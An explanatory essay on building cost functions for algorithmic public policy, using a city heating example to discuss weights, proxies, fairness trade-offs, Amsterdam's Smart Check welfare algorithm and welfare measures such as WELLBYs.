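# Designing the cost function for algorithmic policy: learning and measuring human interests such as justice, security and affordability

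## What it means to give public policy a cost function

A cost function for public policy is a formula that assigns each possible outcome of a policy a number, with lower numbers for better outcomes, so that an algorithm can search for the policy with the lowest score. Economists usually reverse the sign and maximise the result, which they call an objective function or a welfare function. An algorithmic policy is a rule for public decisions, such as who gets a subsidised flat or how high a tax should be, that comes from optimising such a formula or from applying a score that a computer learned from data. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "algorithmic policy" for the matching rules of a food donation service. The people affected by the service built computer models of their own views, and the service used these models to cast votes on their behalf.

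Mathematical methods for finding the best score are old and work well. Writing the formula for the score is harder, because interests such as justice or security have no natural units, and somebody has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

### What an optimiser needs

An optimisation problem has four parts: a set of options, a model that predicts what each option would cause, constraints that rule some options out, and a cost function that ranks the rest. People tend to forget the cost function because good constraints seem like they should be enough to determine the choice.

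Restrictions rarely narrow a decision to a single option. *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, by the mathematician George Dantzig (1981), gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. This involves 4,900 yes-or-no decisions (whether to give a particular man a particular job) and 140 restrictions, since every man needs a job and every job needs a man. 70! different assignments, more than 10¹⁰⁰, satisfy all the restrictions, which provide no basis for ranking one assignment above another.

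### A city chooses how to heat itself

Suppose a city council must choose a winter heating scheme. It cares about three interests, which are things that matter to people and that policy can affect. It wants households to be able to pay their bills (affordability), the heat to stay on (security), and no district to do much worse than the others (justice).

None of these interests is a number yet, so the council needs an indicator for each, a measurable quantity that stands in for it: the share of income that households spend on heating, the hours per winter that an average household goes without heat, and the gap in those hours between the best-served and the worst-served district. An indicator that replaces what people want is a proxy, and it can differ from what they want. For example, a count of hours without heat does not include the hours when a pensioner keeps the radiators off to save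 money.

The general form of the cost function is then

J(policy) = sum over interests of (weight × shortfall)

or, in symbols, J(p) = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ(p). Here p is a policy and k runs over the interests. The shortfall sₖ(p) is the distance by which the indicator for interest k misses its target under policy p, and it is zero if the policy meets the target. The weight wₖ is the cost of one unit of that shortfall. J is the total, and the best policy is the one with the lowest J among those that the constraints allow, for instance those within the city's heating budget.

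These invented figures show how much the weights affect the result. The column for bills is in percentage points of income above the target, and the other two are in hours.

| Scheme | Bills | Hours without heat | District gap | J with weights 2, 1, 1 | J with weights 2, 1, 2 | J with weights 10, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel vouchers | 2 | 20 | 12 | 36 | 48 | **52** |
| Pipe repairs | 5 | 6 | 8 | **24** | 32 | 64 |
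| Backup boilers in the worst-served district | 4 | 15 | 2 | 25 | **27** | 57 |

The forecasts are the same throughout, but each scheme comes out best under one set of weights. Engineers could agree on every figure in the first three columns and still be unable to tell the council which scheme to choose. The weights set the rate at which the city will trade one outcome for another. With a weight of 2 on bills and 1 on hours without heat, it will accept up to two more hours without heat to lower bills by one percentage point of income.

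A weighted sum also gives the twentieth hour without heat the same weight as the first. Anyone who has sat through a long winter power cut will doubt that the two are equally bad. Dantzig met this objection at his first big presentation, when the statistician Harold Hotelling said that the world is non-linear. John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that one should use the method only if the application satisfies its axioms. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right about the world, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the non-linear relations that planners meet. For heating, the council could give long outages more weight per hour than short ones.

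A government could also take an interest out of the sum and make it a constraint, for example by requiring that no district go more than ten hours without heat, whatever that does to bills. Phil Tinline's essay in The Ideas Letter, *The Cult of Optimization*, is mostly hostile to the spread of optimisation, but he points out that a government can set strict limits on inequality in this way and accept the loss of efficiency. His main complaint is that optimisation favours whatever one can measure. In the heating example, that complaint applies to the choice of indicators, which is made before any computation.

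### Putting people into the formula

J as written adds up interests averaged over residents, so it doesn't show how any one resident fares. Economists represent individuals with utility, a number for how well off one person is or how much that person prefers an outcome. Some preferences don't fit into such numbers, including the lexicographic preferences mentioned in *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022). A person with lexicographic preferences ranks outcomes by one criterion and considers others only to break ties. A tenant who would not accept one extra minute of cold for any sum of money has such preferences, and no finite weight on bills will represent that tenant correctly.

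A social welfare function combines the utilities of everyone concerned into one number, W(U₁, …, Uₙ). The simplest example is a plain average, and the family of power means provides many others. A welfare weight is how much a unit of benefit to one person or group counts relative to a unit for another. Welfare weights differ from the weights in J, which compare interests. A council could agree on how bad outages are compared with high bills and still disagree about whether a poor household's outage should count double.

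### A short history of planning by objective

The social welfare function dates from a 1938 article by the American economist Abram Bergson. Paul Samuelson's memoir of his friend, *Abram Bergson*, credits Bergson with showing how to separate value judgements from testable claims. For example, data on pipes can show whether repairs will cut outages to six hours, but no amount of it can show whether an hour without heat matters half as much as a percentage point of income.

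Samuelson elaborated the idea in 1947, but the two men left it almost completely open. Samuelson himself said that any possible opinion was admissible as a welfare function. *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) defends the concept against the common belief that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 had invalidated it, but also calls it useless for making policy decisions as it stood. The function had no particular shape beyond the principle that society gains when somebody gains and nobody loses, so a planner had no specific formula to minimise.

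In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1952) gave governments a way to compute policy. Economists normally put a tax rate into a model and solve for employment. Tinbergen instead fixed employment at the figure the government wants (the target) and solved for the tax rate (the instrument). In general, such a system has a solution only if there are as many instruments as targets. A city that can adjust only the size of a fuel voucher will not hit separate targets for bills, outages and the district gap, except by luck, but it can still choose the size that minimises J, which assigns a penalty to each miss.

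Tinbergen knew that fixed targets were a simplification. In a 1959 essay, reprinted as Tinbergen (1998), *Problems of planning economic policy*, he listed justice and freedom among the aims of economic policy, alongside consumption, equitable distribution, cultural opportunities and status, and said that pursuing them together means choosing relative weights. Planners settle for targets such as full employment and stable prices because they know too little to maximise welfare itself. He thought the most basic gap in their knowledge was that they could not compare different people's satisfaction. Without that comparison, they cannot say whether raising A's income at B's expense is an improvement, and many policy decisions are of this kind.

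Meanwhile, work for the military had produced a solution to the computing problem. In late 1946 Dantzig was adviser to the US Air Force Comptroller. He had a satisfactory model of the Air Force's activities but no objective; those in authority issued ground rules instead. Dantzig recalls that commanders, when pressed, said the goal was to win the war, but a Navy man would want to do it by building battleships and an Air Force general would want bombers, so the means became the goal. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to make the objective explicit, as a linear expression to minimise subject to linear constraints, and that summer he proposed the simplex method for solving such problems. By 1981 it could find the best of the 70! job assignments in about a second. Ad hoc planning nevertheless persisted in government, which Dantzig (1983), a second version of the memoir, attributes to the many special-interest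 groups involved.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had made an extensive proposal of the same kind in 1939, which the Soviet authorities neglected. His Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (Kantorovich, 1975), described the approach as treating the whole economy as one system, steered towards a consistent goal. Solving the problem also produces what are now usually called shadow prices. The shadow price of a binding constraint is the amount by which the optimum would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. For the heating scheme's budget, it would be the fall in J from one more million. Because J is built from the council's weights, the shadow price depends on them too, even though it looks like a technical figure.

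Kantorovich acknowledged that models described industrial production better than they described what consumers wanted. Choosing the right objective function became hard once a plan had to suit consumers as well as save resources. The lecture lists things one can do about this, such as compromising between several criteria or leaving the consumer side to experts. But 36 years after the original proposal, and even though his government planned an entire economy, Kantorovich concluded that "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution."

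The free-market economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek had a more radical objection. *AI May Usurp the Market in Guiding Public Policy Decisions* (Samothrakis, 2019) summarises it as the claim that planners can neither model the world well enough nor find a signal of how good a solution is, whereas a market has prices. Better computers help with the modelling but don't supply the signal, which in the heating case means the weights. Samothrakis was fairly hopeful about planning with AI, but observed that public bodies in 2019 were mostly using it for simple predictions, such as whether a given person would commit a crime.

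### Why accuracy is not a neutral objective

The city might try to leave the value judgments to someone else and only train a model to forecast, as accurately as possible, which households will lose heat.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that the values are already in there. They write social welfare as a weighted average of utilities:

welfare(π; w) = average over people of w(x) · u(x, y; π)

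where π is the policy, x describes a person, y is the true outcome for that person, u is the person's utility under the policy and w is the welfare weight that the planner chooses. Now let u be 1 when the prediction for a person is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and set every w to 1. The formula has become ordinary accuracy. Whoever maximises accuracy is therefore maximising a particular welfare function, one in which a correct prediction is worth the same to everybody.

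Suppose 900 households are in a district with good records and 100 are in a district with poor ones (the figures are again invented). Model A is right for 95% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 905 households in total. Model B is right for 90% of both, or 900 households. Model A is more accurate overall, but it is no better than a coin toss for the second district. Model B makes 45 fewer correct predictions in the first district and 40 more in the second, so it is the better choice if a correct prediction in the second district is worth more than 1.125 times one in the first. That extra weight is easy to justify if families in the second district have no other source of heat.

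The algebra is hard to fault, since one can read any unweighted average this way. The equal weights seem less objectionable than the choice of u. Plenty of people would defend counting everyone equally, but hardly anyone cares about being correctly predicted for its own sake, whereas a household does care about being warm. Rosenfeld and Xu make a related point with a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. Maximising accuracy ignores how much each student gains from passing, and some of the students the model selects may not turn up.

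Even a perfect forecast doesn't determine who should get help. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, sets out three principles that institutions use: give the resource to whoever is worst off beforehand, as US homelessness services mostly do; to whoever will be best off afterwards, as some elite public schools do; or to whoever gains most, as in battlefield triage. Given identical predictions, one spare boiler could easily go to a different flat under each principle.

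Rosenfeld and Xu conclude that welfare should become a core principle of machine learning, alongside optimisation, generalisation and expressivity (how rich a class of functions a model can represent). They want designers to state what is scarce, who receives it and how people will react. Reactions matter because if the city gives more weight to households that report a greater need for heat, households have a reason to exaggerate. They concede that welfare economics has weaknesses, including the comparison of utilities between people and the reliance on a central planner. Their proposal therefore doesn't close the gap that Tinbergen described, but it makes the gap harder to ignore when training a model.

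Designers of a cost function also have to decide whose welfare it includes. A heating company might train a model to minimise its repair costs and succeed, while outages accumulate in districts that are expensive to reach. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues the goals of its operator, and socially aligned when its goals account for everyone it affects. They use a social welfare function as the benchmark for social alignment, and say that nobody can fully attain it in practice.

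### Where the numbers come from

The most direct way to set the formula's weights is for the council to debate them, vote, and write down 2, 1 and 1. Everyone can then see the weights and argue about them, but few councillors could say what a weight of 2 commits them to until they have seen which policies it selects.

Another way is to learn the function from people. The city shows residents pairs of schemes, records which they prefer and fits the weights that best explain their answers. The idea is older than machine learning. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch and his school interviewed policy-makers about their trade-off rates to build a welfare function for planning. *WeBuildAI* extended this approach to the people whom the algorithm affects.

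The city can instead simulate the values, using a model of people to compute how they would fare under each scheme without asking anybody. A model of a building and a human body can estimate how cold a tenant would feel after six hours without heat. This gives the council better figures for the harm done by an outage. The figures don't measure how that harm compares with a higher bill unless the model also imitates people's choices, and then the result depends on how accurate the imitation is.

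Most real systems will mix these methods, and the city faces the same four questions whichever it uses. What should it measure if it cares about justice but can only count hours? How should it combine several interests, and the claims of many people, in one score? How can it learn the weights from people who may never have thought about them? And what happens when a powerful optimiser minimises an imperfect formula?

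## Turning justice, security and affordability into numbers

A council has to choose the indicators in a cost function before it can argue about their weights. Affordability, security and justice each have several reasonable indicators, and the choice among them often changes which household counts as worse off or which scheme counts as better.

### From an interest to an indicator

To build an indicator, the council first states the interest and lists what people would observe if there were more or less of it. It then picks some of those observations as proxies and tests whether the proxies rise and fall with the interest.

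Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn the first three steps into a procedure. (A reward function is an objective function for training programs that learn by trial and error.) In their example of a car trip, the designer lists everything the trip should achieve, such as avoiding traffic or driving smoothly, and asks why each item matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so the designer replaces it with "minimise time". The designer keeps asking until there is no further reason to give, and the remaining goals are the fundamental objectives. For each one, the designer then looks for outcome variables, which are measurable proxies such as the trip's duration in seconds.

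Suppose a councillor proposes replacing old pipes as a goal of the heating scheme. Old pipes matter because they cause outages, and outages matter because flats get cold. But flats also get cold when people can't afford to heat them, so warmth is the more fundamental objective. A council that put kilometres of new pipe into its cost function would get new pipe even where it didn't make flats warmer. Dantzig's Air Force generals made the same mistake when they treated bombers as the goal.

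Shi and Knox offer remedies for three common problems:

| Problem | Remedy | In the heating example |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable proxy exists | Break the objective into more concrete parts | Split "justice" into the district gap and the wait for repairs |
| The proxy can't be observed in time | Use one of its causes instead | Use indoor temperature in place of illness that shows up months later |
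| Somebody can game the proxy | Use several, so that gaming them all takes roughly the behaviour one wanted | Check the company's outage log against thermometers in a sample of flats |

The third remedy is the hardest to rely on, because the designer has to know that no policy can easily satisfy all the proxies while failing at the goal they stand for. Shi and Knox's own example shows how easily a designer can miss such a policy. They use peak acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) as proxies for collisions, but a car can roll into a cyclist without much of either.

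Adding proxies also costs money and can lead to counting the same harm twice, as when a score includes both outages and the cold they cause. To choose proxies, Shi and Knox draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A variable is covered if the designer measures it or if all of its direct causes are covered. The designer then picks the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything of interest, which a standard network algorithm can find quickly. If outages and high prices were the only causes of cold flats, the city could skip the thermometers and use the outage log and billing data. But poor insulation is also a cause, and once it is in the graph, those two sources are no longer enough. Shi and Knox assume that designers can work out the causal links, and they report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work for a whole city.

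### Testing a proxy: health spending and illness

The fourth step, testing the proxy, is easy to do badly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for additional care, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

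The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

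Yet the tool predicted spending, as its makers had trained it to do, about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and to how doctors and Black patients interact. Using predicted spending to measure illness therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients, even though the tool never used race as an input.

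They then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so checking overall accuracy would hardly have revealed this disparity. When the manufacturer checked the original tool on 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

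That figure probably overstates the repair's success a little. A count of diagnosed conditions misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor, and the new index includes a prediction of health, so it overlaps with the measure used to judge it. The evidence of bias in the original tool is much stronger, since the blood tests agree with the diagnoses.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later discussion of the case, argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a proxy for illness, because the two rise together across the whole population. The useful test compares groups at the same level of the proxy. A city that wants to use gas consumption to measure the need for heat should take flats with equal consumption and check whether those of poorer households are colder. An article from the think tank Brookings points out that auditors can run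 such tests from the scores, without seeing the code. But they have to know what the score should have predicted, which is why Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells developers to write down the ideal target before they work with any data.

### Affordability

The most common indicator of affordability divides a cost by income. Suppose the council calls heating affordable if it takes no more than 10% of a household's income. The alternative is to subtract instead of dividing, and ask whether the household has enough left for everything else. The two tests can give opposite answers (monthly figures in euros, invented):

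| | Parent with two children | Couple in a large house |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Heating | 120 | 660 |
| Heating as a share of income | 8% (passes) | 11% (fails) |
| Rent | 900 | 1,500 |
| Left after rent and heating | 480 | 3,840 |
| Other basic needs | 800 | 700 |
| Left after basic needs | −320 (fails) | 3,140 (passes) |

A voucher scheme based on the ratio would help the couple and ignore the parent. Few people would want that, but the second test has drawbacks too. Somebody has to decide what counts as a basic need and price it. The test also combines heating costs with rent. The parent would be 200 euros short even if heating were free, so no heating scheme can make this family pass the test. The council would therefore get no credit for helping them if the cost function counts the households that fail, but it would get credit if the function adds up the missing euros,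 since halving the heating bill reduces the family's shortfall from 320 to 260.

Both tests go wrong when people save money by staying cold. A pensioner with an income of 1,200 euros a month who heats one room for 60 euros spends 5% of that income on heating. If a price rise leads the pensioner to turn off the last radiator, the share falls to zero and heating appears perfectly affordable. The council can avoid this by using what it would cost the pensioner to keep the whole flat warm. If that were 180 euros, it would take 15% of income. This figure comes from a model of the building, though, so errors in the model would affect the indicator.

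### Security

For crime, the easiest indicator to obtain is the number of offences that the police record. This number depends on how much crime there is, how many victims report it and how hard the police look for it. Suppose a district has 250 burglaries a year and residents report 40% of them, so the police record 100. After the city opens a police station in the district, burglaries fall to 220, but reporting is easier and rises to 60%, so the police record 132. Recorded burglary has risen by 32% although actual burglary has fallen by 12%, and an algorithm that minimises recorded crime would close the station. Obermeyer and colleagues note a related problem: policing algorithms predict measured crime, so their predictions also reflect the extra scrutiny that some groups receive.

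Victimisation surveys avoid much of this by asking a random sample of residents what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police. They cost more, leave out people without a fixed address, and rarely have enough respondents to give reliable estimates for a single neighbourhood.

Surveys can also measure whether people feel safe, or whether they avoid going out after dark. The answers need not follow the crime rate. In the district with the new station, fear might rise because the local newspaper prints the police figures. Even if the residents are mistaken, a person who stays at home every evening out of fear has lost something. But if fear is the only indicator, a reassuring poster campaign can score as well as a fall in burglaries. Using the victimisation survey and the question about fear together seems better than using either alone. The police figures can serve as a check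 on serious crimes that victims nearly always report.

An average is not enough to measure security of heating, because people also want protection from disasters. In an invented example, one network loses heat for 6 hours every winter, while another loses it for 2 hours in 19 winters out of 20 and for 62 hours in the twentieth. The second has the lower average, 5 hours, but most tenants with a baby or a bad chest would prefer the first. A council can instead use the worst winter as its indicator, or the average of the worst 5% of winters, which here is also 62 hours.

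The worst case is hard to estimate. A city with thirty years of records has seen only one or two such winters, so its figure will come mostly from engineers' assumptions. Planning for the worst case can also use up the budget, since there is always some rarer disaster left to prepare for. Reporting the average and the bad-winter figure separately at least lets councillors see how much of one they would give up to improve the other.

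### Justice

The district gap is easy to compute as an indicator of justice, but including it in the cost function can reward making one district colder for nobody's benefit. Suppose the city has two districts of equal size, one with 2 hours a winter without heat and the other with 14. The average is 8 hours and the gap is 12, so with a weight of 1 on each, they add 20 to the score. If the city switches off the first district's heating for 12 extra hours, the average rises to 14 and the gap falls to zero, so they add only 14.

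A council could prevent this by weighting the gap less, but the difficulty starts with the idea of justice that the gap is meant to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a distinction the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in 1974. Some complaints of injustice compare people, as when one district waits longer for repairs than another. Others need no comparison, because a person can be owed something regardless of what anyone else gets. If every household is owed a warm bedroom, the right indicator is how far each one falls short of that, and making other homes colder doesn't improve it. This indicator ignores inequality above the minimum, so a council that cares about both kinds of justice needs two indicators.

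Justice also depends on procedure. A family that loses its voucher over a clerical error has reason to complain even if such errors are equally common in every district. The city can track how many refusals come with reasons and how long appeals take. The share of appeals that succeed is harder to interpret, since a high share may mean that the appeals office is fair or that the first decisions are careless.

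When a city uses predictions to decide whom to help or investigate, it can also measure how often the algorithm is wrong about each group. Most of the technical literature on algorithmic fairness concerns this measure, and it describes a mathematical obstacle.

### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Suppose the city uses a model to flag voucher applications for investigation. In the North district, half of the applications contain serious errors, and in the South, a fifth do. These shares are the base rates. The table shows the model's results in the North and two versions of its results in the South. The figures are again invented.

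| | North | South, with equally reliable flags | South, with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with serious errors | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of faulty applications that the model misses | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of faultless applicants whom it flags | 20% | 5% | 20% |
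| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 10% | 4% | 16% |

In the first version for the South, a flag means the same thing in both districts, but an honest applicant in the North is four times as likely to be investigated. In the second version, honest applicants run the same risk in both districts, but half of the flags in the South are wrong. The last row favours the South in the first version and the North in the second. The city could equalise that row by allowing 100 wrong flags in the South, but then both of the other measures would differ between the districts.

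The figures follow from a formula in Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct, FNR the share of faulty applications that the model misses, and FPR the share of faultless applicants whom it flags. Out of N applicants, the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N applicants without errors gives

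FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the formula implies that their FPRs differ, except in trivial cases such as a model with no false positives.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7, for example, turn out to be positive. They also require both groups to have the same average score x among people who turn out negative and the same average score y among people who turn out positive. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate b, so (1 − b)x + by = b, or (1 − b)x = b(1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this equation with the same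 x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Both papers appeared during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending. Chouldechova explains that, because of this gap, the error rates had to differ somewhat if a high-risk label was to be equally reliable for both groups.

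Philosophers disagree about which criterion should give way, and the theorems don't settle the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Brian Hedden holds that a score must mean the same thing for every group and that no other statistical criterion is necessary for fairness. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for everyone else. For investigations, the risk to an honest applicant seems more pressing, because an honest applicant gains nothing from knowing that flags are equally reliable everywhere. For handing out spare boilers, there is a stronger case for a score that means the same thing in every district.

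### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced this choice when it began developing Smart Check in 2019, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation could involve bank statements, a summons to a meeting or a visit to the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the model as trained on 3,400 past investigations, with 15 inputs that excluded nationality, gender and age. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates.

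For the analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data and handed over the totals. These are the results for its first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
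| Share of applicants without problems whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Three of the four measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong, shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigation. It rejected the share of wrong flags because that measure mostly reflected the model's efficiency.

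To remove the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the cases that had not. The first model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. On the test data, the new model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate.

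In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more applications for investigation than caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding the ones that warranted it. The city ended the pilot that November, having spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

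Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports traces the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played a part, since splitting 1,600 applications by nationality and outcome leaves small groups. Whatever the cause, equal error rates among last year's applicants don't guarantee equal rates among this year's, so a city that relies on them has to keep measuring them.

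The theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure, but a bad model can often improve on several at once. If the model in the South district had begun with 320 wrong flags alongside its 160 correct ones, halving the wrong flags would bring both the reliability of its flags and the risk to honest applicants closer to the North's. Lighthouse Reports also compares fairness to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another, but this goes further than the mathematics. There was, however, a conflict between groups in Amsterdam, where the adjustment for nationality widened the existing gap between parents and other applicants.

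### Do fairness metrics measure justice?

The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of the entire system that makes a decision, including the officials, the appeals process and the people being judged. On this view, asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error, because the algorithm is only one part of that system.

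He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and defendants would still struggle to challenge a score they couldn't understand. Equal error rates would not fix either problem. His example from hiring is a video tool that gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass a bias audit and still be worthless. Employers mostly use tools like it for poorly paid jobs, and no fairness metric captures that inequality, because each metric is applied to one system at a time.

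The people who use an algorithm also change its effects. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within any one county, the two groups benefited about equally. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the statewide disparity.

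Narayanan's last objection is political. No theorem determines how much disparity a society should tolerate or how much past injustice a company or city must repair, and he thinks experts who settle such questions by picking a metric are avoiding a public argument.

Much of this is convincing, especially the point about appeals, which a cost function can easily leave out because they cost money and don't show up in accuracy. But the metrics can still be useful. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers as well as its model, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. That bias had gone unmeasured, and the city returned to the caseworkers' process when it scrapped Smart Check. Without an explicit measure of error, the city could have assumed that it had avoided bias by dropping the model. Narayanan allows for this use of metrics. The textbook he wrote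 with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt uses fairness metrics to reveal problems and advises against imposing them as constraints. He also wants governments to state the goals of their algorithms in terms the public can understand.

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, show what such a statement might contain. They break the choice of a metric into six questions:

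1. What does the decision maker gain from the decisions?
2. What do the people affected gain or lose?
3. Which groups should one compare?
4. What gives a person a claim to equal treatment?
5. Should the result be equality, or something else, such as the best possible outcome for the worst-off group?
6. How much of the decision maker's own goal is fairness worth?

A city that publishes its answers gives residents something definite to attack. "We minimised bias" gives them very little.

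The questions assume, however, that the decision maker's goal is reasonable. In Amsterdam, the welfare recipients' council disputed that assumption. It wrote to the city that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city could have answered all six questions without considering de Zwart's proposal, because a cost function can only rank the options that someone has included.

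## Measuring welfare directly: reported satisfaction, felt discomfort and willingness to pay

A council that takes all this advice ends up with a long list of indicators, each of which needs a weight. It could instead try to measure how well residents' lives are going. If cold flats and high bills both make life worse, a good measure of welfare should reflect both, in the right proportion. Researchers measure welfare in four main ways, each of which captures something different.

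### Four ways to find out how people fare

Life satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The survey doesn't need to ask about heating, because analysts can compare the scores of people who had outages with those of similar people who had none, and treat the difference as the effect of the outages. The score covers whatever respondents had in mind, which makes the method attractive but also makes the number hard to interpret.

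People's satisfaction with their lives can differ from how they feel day to day. In 2006, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a measure of daily feelings called the U-index. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the bus ride to work, and rate how strongly they felt various emotions in each. An episode is unpleasant if the strongest emotion in it was negative, and the U-index is the share of time spent in unpleasant episodes. A tenant who is awake for 16 hours and spends 4 of them miserable in a cold kitchen has a U-index of 25% if no other episode was unpleasant. Because the index only compares a person's emotions with one another, it doesn't matter much if some people give higher ratings than others. But it counts an hour of mild irritation the same as an hour of agony.

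Economists have traditionally preferred willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for an improvement. Analysts can ask about it in a survey or infer it from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for flats on a reliable heating network. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for assessing spending proposals, allows surveys only where good evidence from behaviour is lacking, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent.

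The economist Amartya Sen objected that neither satisfaction nor spending shows what a person is free to do. Suppose one tenant keeps their flat at 15 degrees because they like fresh air, and a neighbour does so because they can't afford more heating. Both might report the same satisfaction, but only the first could have a warm flat. Capability measures record what people are able to do or be. ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire for adults, covers five capabilities: feeling settled and secure, having love and friendship, being independent, achieving things and enjoying themselves. Weights from a survey of the public turn the answers into a score between 0 and 1. Somebody still has to choose which capabilities to include, so this method shortens the council's list of interests but doesn't eliminate it.

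### Valuing pipe repairs in WELLBYs

Life satisfaction has an official price in Britain. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) defines a WELLBY as one point of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. The value of a policy is then

people affected × change in life satisfaction × years × value of one WELLBY

and the recommended value of one WELLBY is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

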